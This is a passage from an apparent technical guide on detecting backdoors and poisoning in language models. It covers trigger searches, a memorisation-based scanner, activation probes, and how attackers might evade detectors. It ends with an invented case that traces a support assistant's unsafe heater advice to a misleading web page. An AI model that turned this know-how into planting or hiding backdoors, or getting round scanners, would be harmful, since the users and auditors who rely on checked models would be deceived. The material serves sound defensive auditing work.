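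The main obstacle is the size of H, which has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers therefore approximate H or avoid it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids it by retrieving the training passages that most resemble the output. This takes much less computation, but resemblance does not prove that a passage affected the output. For example, a search for the source of a false claim might return an article that debunks it.

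*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes another way to avoid calculating a gradient for every training example. The method makes two altered versions of the model, one by lowering the loss and one by raising it, and looks for training examples that the two versions predict differently. Its estimates agreed closely with the results of retraining models from scratch. Such validation takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours for it, or almost eight months on one chip.

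Planted text is particularly hard to trace if it repeats the same claim many times. If 250 documents train a model in the same behaviour, removing one barely changes the model, so each may receive a low attribution score. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on invented facts, which can only come from known training documents. It reports that redundant and distracting text lowers the methods' performance.

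Different attribution methods can also identify different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should therefore choose the methods in advance and report all the results. Attribution works by tracing an output, so it can help explain a harmful answer but cannot find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

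### Searching for the trigger

The simplest search tries many words and checks whether any of them sets off the harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues tested this method on models from their collection of about 800, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their candidates were about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and they inserted each one into about 150 prompts. The planted trigger was the most effective candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17.

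This test was easier than a real search because the researchers made sure the trigger was among the candidates and inserted it where it had appeared in training. It still required about 3.6 million replies per model. Trying every pair of those tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates, so this method cannot find long triggers.

Tokens other than the trigger can produce the harmful behaviour. In one Qwen model trained to call harmful prompts safe after a trigger, 97 per cent of the random tokens had the same effect, so finding the trigger at the top of the list meant little. In an OLMo model, the trigger ranked 23rd. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the method finds the trigger wherever the backdoor works.

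A more advanced search uses the model's gradients to improve a short string step by step. It never recovered a planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. In the accompanying post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report better results with a measure of how strongly a token changes the model's reliance on the parameters that produce refusals. This measure, combined with a measure of refusal itself, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time.

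Microsoft researchers found a way to reduce the number of candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generate text with 510 different settings. This often produces memorised training examples.
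2. Find character strings that recur in this text.
3. Score pieces of these strings by how much they affect the model's internal calculations and output.
4. Put the ten best candidates before ordinary questions and check whether the replies change sharply.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = γA + δH + ζD

Here A measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, H measures the uncertainty of the reply, and D measures how probable the model's usual reply remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A real trigger tends to make A, H and D low, because the model largely ignores the question and gives a different, more predictable reply.

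The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and it found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. In the missed cases, the trigger did not stand out in the generated text or did not reach the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0 to 23 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

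The trigger does not always have to match exactly. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. However, the scanner depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of it in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

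Researchers disagree about whether a tester has to know what behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues argue that the tester must, because a model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, it will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The Microsoft scanner can find some triggers without this knowledge. But for models trained to write insecure code, its last step measured insecure code directly, so that part of the test did rely on knowing the behaviour. A person also has to decide whether a behaviour is malicious.

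A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street illustrates how hard it can be to find backdoors in larger models. One entrant, zxsimon, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants received the parameters of three backdoored DeepSeek-V3 models, each with 671 billion parameters, and could inspect their activations. They knew that every model had a backdoor. Another entrant, tushard, reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that, according to the organisers, three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one model and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

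### Scanning internal activations

A probe is meant to detect a backdoor while it is active. To build a simple one, researchers average a model's activations for triggered prompts and for normal prompts, then subtract the normal average from the triggered one. If w is this difference and h is the activation for a new prompt, the score is w · h. A high score means that the new activation resembles those for triggered prompts.

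Reese and colleagues report results for such probes on 40 language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.935. They detected backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger more reliably (average AUC 0.998) than those trained to respond at any later point (0.865). The researchers used known triggers to build the probes, so these results don't show that a probe can find an unknown backdoor.

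Some evidence suggests that probes can work without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which probes built from general pairs of examples detected imminent harmful behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. An operator could run such a probe during normal use and block suspicious replies without finding the trigger. The models in that experiment had deliberately planted backdoors, and other backdoors may leave a weaker signal.

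*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal patterns distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns reduced the switching.

### What a clean benchmark or a failed search shows

A backdoored model can do well on a benchmark because the questions almost never contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the chance that a benchmark of 10,000 questions contains it at least once is

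1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

Even then, one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text.

Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models' average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of those of models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on one of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10 points, and the researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. However, they measured the shifts against matching clean models, which testers seldom have, and harmless fine-tuning may also change the score.

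A failed search can rule out only the backdoors it would have found. For example, trying 24,000 single tokens at the end of a prompt is weak evidence against triggers that are phrases or writing styles, or that appear elsewhere in the prompt. If 10,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful reply, the rate for similar prompts is probably below 0.03 per cent, but that limit does not apply to prompts an attacker chooses deliberately.

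How much a clean scan should reassure a tester depends on the scanner's detection rate. If π is the probability of a backdoor before the scan, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

P = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

If 1 per cent of similar models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88 per cent of backdoors with no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the probability that a model has one from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If the scanner cannot detect the kind of backdoor in question, the probability stays at 1 per cent.

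Published detection rates may be too optimistic for backdoors unlike those tested. In one round of the TrojAI programme, the four best detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly. When the researchers then tested these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the same kind of change made little difference. Attackers may also train a model to evade a known detector, although in tests this often weakened the backdoor or damaged the model.

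A search can also find a trigger in a model that nobody has poisoned. Reese and colleagues call such triggers natural trojans. They can arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows show grass. A working trigger therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but not that someone planted it.

Before relying on a clean scan, a tester can plant several kinds of harmless backdoor in copies of the model and scan those copies the same way. If the scan misses a short trigger phrase planted in a copy, its failure to find one in the original is only weak evidence that none exists.

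## Tracing a changed answer to its cause

An investigation should begin with the quick checks, which also cover the most common causes. Repeating a question takes minutes, while searching for a trigger can take millions of replies. The case below and all its numbers are invented.

### The complaint

A company sells electric heaters and runs a support assistant with web search. The assistant uses a model with public parameters. A hosting company serves this model under a name that can switch to newer versions. On 12 May, a customer reports that the assistant called a heater safe to use in a bathroom, although according to the manual it is not. Because a wrong answer could injure someone, the company immediately replaces the assistant's answer to this question with the manual's text and investigates on a copy of the system.

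The company monitors the assistant with 200 questions that have known answers, including this one. In early March, the company asked each question 50 times and stored the replies with the documents the search had returned. It also stored 50 runs with search off and a spare set of 50 runs with search on. The table shows how often the assistant answered the bathroom question correctly in March and in each later check.

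| Date and system | Documents the model received | Correct, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| March, usual service | Live search | 46 |
| May, usual service | Live search | 35 |
| March, usual service | None | 38 |
| May, usual service | None | 37 |
| May, usual service | Saved in March | 45 |
| May, usual service | Saved in May | 34 |
| May, pinned March version | Live search | 36 |
| May, same parameters on another server | Saved in May | 35 |
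| May, usual service | Saved in May, minus one new page | 45 |

### Repeating the question and comparing with the baseline

The tester first sends the customer's exact question in ten new chats, and two of the replies are wrong. The customer's earlier messages therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the assistant may not have changed since March, when it was wrong in 8 per cent of runs. At that rate, ten runs contain two or more errors 19 per cent of the time.

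The next check compares the 50 runs from March with 50 new ones. The company uses another language model to judge the replies, so a change in the judge could lower the score even if the replies were just as good. The tester rules this out by having today's judge rescore the stored March replies, and the result is still 46. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but only if they are the same both times.

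If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of correct answers, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and p is the share for all runs together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ is 0.92, p₂ is 0.70 and p is 0.81, so z is 0.22/0.078, or about 2.8. The p-value is about 0.005, so an unchanged system would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 200 comparisons. The method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which estimates the error of each share separately, gives a z of 2.9. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small counts, gives a p-value of 0.009. Run-to-run variation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but anything that changed between March and May could be the cause.

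Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Here, doing so could hide the fault, because the correct answer is still the most common one in May and greedy decoding might produce it every time.

### One question or two hundred

The p-value of 0.005 is persuasive because the customer's complaint pointed to this question before anyone looked at the May runs. It would be much weaker evidence if the company had found the question by scanning all 200. Even if nothing had changed, a scan at the 5 per cent level should produce about 10 false alarms (200 × 0.05), or fewer if the assistant answers many questions the same way every time. The chance that at least one of 200 independent questions would have a p-value of 0.005 or less is 63 per cent (1 − 0.995^200).

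One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5 per cent by the number of questions, which gives 0.00025. The bathroom question would then have to fall from 46 to 30 correct answers to count as significant. Holm's method starts with the same threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it slightly for each larger one. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions. Under it, a p-value of 0.005 would count as significant only if about 20 of the 200 questions had values at least that low. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg to all the comparisons a tester makes, including those the tester might prefer not to report.

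However, a strict threshold misses real changes. If the true rate fell from 92 to 70 per cent, 50 runs on each date would reach the Bonferroni threshold only about one time in five. It is better to use the scan to find suspicious questions and then retest only those with fresh runs.

Suppose that nine questions, including the one about the bathroom, get significantly fewer correct answers in May at the 5 per cent level. The tester asks each of the other eight 100 more times. This takes 800 requests, compared with 10,000 for another full scan. With eight tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00625. Two questions, both about the same heater, have p-values below that. One had 47 correct answers out of 50 in March and 72 out of 100 in the fresh runs, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. The drops in the other six may well have been due to chance.

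The confirmation must leave out the May runs that led the tester to choose these questions. It should also replace the original March baseline with the spare March runs, because questions that did unusually well in the original runs are more likely to be flagged. By a rough calculation, reusing the original baseline would let a false alarm pass a second test at the 5 per cent level almost one time in five, instead of one time in 40.

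Kaplan took a similar precaution. After a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, he chose the two with the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for them. For one, the decline was about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and 12 with the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal because choosing the largest effects favours those that chance has exaggerated.

Vasilyev had the same problem with dates. He noticed five days in September 2026 on which Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores. Because he had found those days by looking at the data, he did not test them against the rest. Instead, he compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with the days from then on. He still found significant differences in 11 of 12 measures, even though the first group included four ordinary days.

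A company can avoid part of the problem by naming its most important questions in advance. With five safety questions, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.01, and the fall from 46 to 35 would be statistically significant.

The other questions need fewer runs if the company only wants to track average accuracy. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With K runs per question, the variance of the average is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value with one run. Six runs reduce it by 56 per cent, and further runs can't bring the reduction above 67 per cent. Repeated runs of the same question are not independent, so the tester should average them for each question before calculating the standard error.

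### Separating the search from the model

The tester now switches search off. The assistant gets 37 answers right, compared with 38 without search in March, so there is no sign that the model's own knowledge of the heater has changed. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 15, so this check alone can't exclude a moderate decline. The result suggests that the search step caused the changed answers, but a new model that gives more weight to web pages than the old one did would produce the same pattern.

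Replaying saved documents is more informative. Today's assistant gets 45 answers right with the documents from March and 34 with those from May. The model, system prompt and server are the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the documents, unless it is due to chance (z = 2.7). If the March documents had also produced about 34 correct answers, the tester would have looked for the cause in the model, system prompt and server.

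An update to the model could still have contributed in two ways. The model writes its own search queries, so a new version might fetch different pages. It might also base its answer on a page that the old version would have disregarded. The tester therefore runs the pinned March version with live search, and it gets 36 answers right. This makes an update an unlikely cause, provided the hosting company has really kept the old version. Finding an update would have been weak evidence by itself, because at the rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues observed, a ten-week period has about a 15 per cent chance of containing one. Regular checks with B3IT could have narrowed down the date of any update.

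To check the server, the tester rents a GPU, loads the same public parameters and supplies the documents from May. The model gives 35 correct answers, so a fault at the hosting company is also unlikely. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU warn in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because of quantization, software bugs or a wrongly configured chat template. They recommend comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies. Here the check adds little, because the replay had already tested both sets of documents on one server. It would have mattered more if the March documents had failed to restore the right answer.

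### Inspecting the sources

The tester compares the documents saved in March and May. In May, a new review page appears in 30 of the 50 runs, and it wrongly gives the heater a safety rating for bathrooms. The assistant was wrong in 13 of the 30 runs with this page and in 2 of the 20 without it. Another misleading page that tends to appear with this one could be causing the errors, so the tester removes only this page from the saved documents and replays the runs. The assistant then gets 45 answers right.

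That is strong evidence that the page causes the wrong answer, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the page. The reviewer may have confused the heater with a similar model that does have the rating. Two other websites contain the same sentences, which could result from a coordinated campaign or ordinary copying. The date on the page is little help because the publisher can change it.

Poisoned training data can't explain the change by itself, since the pinned model has the same parameters as in March. In theory, the page could contain the trigger for a backdoor. To check, the tester rewords the page but keeps the false claim, then restores the original wording and corrects only the claim. The assistant makes 15 errors in 50 runs with the first version and 3 with the second. The errors depend on the claim and not on the exact wording, so an extensive search for a trigger is not worthwhile.

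Training data would be a more plausible cause if the wrong answer persisted without search and on another server, especially if it first appeared with a new version of the model. Even then, an honest mistake in the data or a guess about a rare fact would be more likely than poisoning. The company would need the developer's help to determine the cause. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to document where they obtained public training data and recommends that they record the web address and date of each page.

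The company decides to give its own manuals priority over other websites on safety questions. It adjusts this rule using the three heater questions, so a good result on those three would prove little. The International Network recommends keeping the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final result, and the same applies to a repair. The company therefore tries the new rule on safety questions about other products. It also plants false documents in its private copy to see whether another misleading page could still affect the answers.

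### Symptoms with more than one explanation

| Symptom | First suspect | What can look the same | How to distinguish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies within minutes | Random sampling or server arithmetic | Searches that return different pages; a fault on some of the servers | Repeat with one fixed set of documents, then on another server |
| Shifts on one date | A new model, system prompt or product version | A new web page; a change in the search software; a new judge model | Replay old documents; score old replies again |
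| Disappears without search | A false or planted page | A correct new page that contradicts an outdated answer key; a new model that trusts pages more | Check the key; give the old model the same pages |
| Appears only with a certain phrase | A backdoor | A phrase that changes the question's meaning or the search query; ordinary sensitivity to wording | Turn search off; try paraphrases, and the phrase in unrelated questions |
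| Stable and wrong | A false claim in the training data | A page that every search returns; an instruction in the system prompt; an outdated answer key | Turn search off; test the model without the system prompt; check the key |

Some changes come and go, so a tester who repeats the question on the wrong day may miss them. From 18 to 24 September 2026, except on 22 September, when its answers returned to normal, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments than usual in Vasilyev's experiment and rated the proposed reforms as less contested. It also gave August 2026 instead of January as its knowledge cutoff (the date up to which it has information).

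Vasilyev suggests that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name on those six days. He also warns that a model's stated cutoff is not a reliable way to identify it. Asking for the cutoff every day takes little effort and may reveal a change, but an unchanged reply is weak evidence that the model is the same. On the days when Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores, for example, it stated its usual cutoff and wrote comments of its usual length.

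### What to keep for the next investigation

The company could replay the documents only because it had saved them in March, and many organisations would not have done so. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected specialists' views at three NIST workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They found no trusted standards for monitoring, and they report that systems often lack baselines, reference answers and unified logs. Workshop participants also said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. A company should therefore decide in advance who investigates, what result triggers an investigation, and when to withdraw an answer before anyone knows the cause.

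ETSI's standard requires operators to log system and user actions for use in investigations. It only recommends that they check the logs for drift and poisoning and make sure they can restore a known good state. It also recommends that developers log every change to a system prompt and offer versioned APIs.

Full logs can conflict with privacy, as Rao and colleagues point out, because customers' conversations may contain personal information. Test questions written by the company don't have this problem, so it can keep complete records of them:

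- **Prompts:** the question, the system prompt, any earlier messages, and anything the product inserts, such as the date.
- **Settings:** temperature, reasoning effort, search setting, language and location.
- **Model identifiers:** the provider, the name requested, the version the provider reports, and the version of the company's own software.
- **Retrieved text:** the search query and the full text of each document, in the order the model received them. A web address is not enough, because the page may change.
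- **Replies and scores:** every full reply, the judge's verdict, and the judge's own version and instructions.
- **Dates:** the time of every run, and of every change the company makes to the system.
- **Repeated baselines:** several runs of each question on each date, with search on and off, plus a spare set for confirming alarms.
- **Known-answer questions:** the correct answer, its source and the date someone last checked it. The company should set some questions aside for testing repairs.
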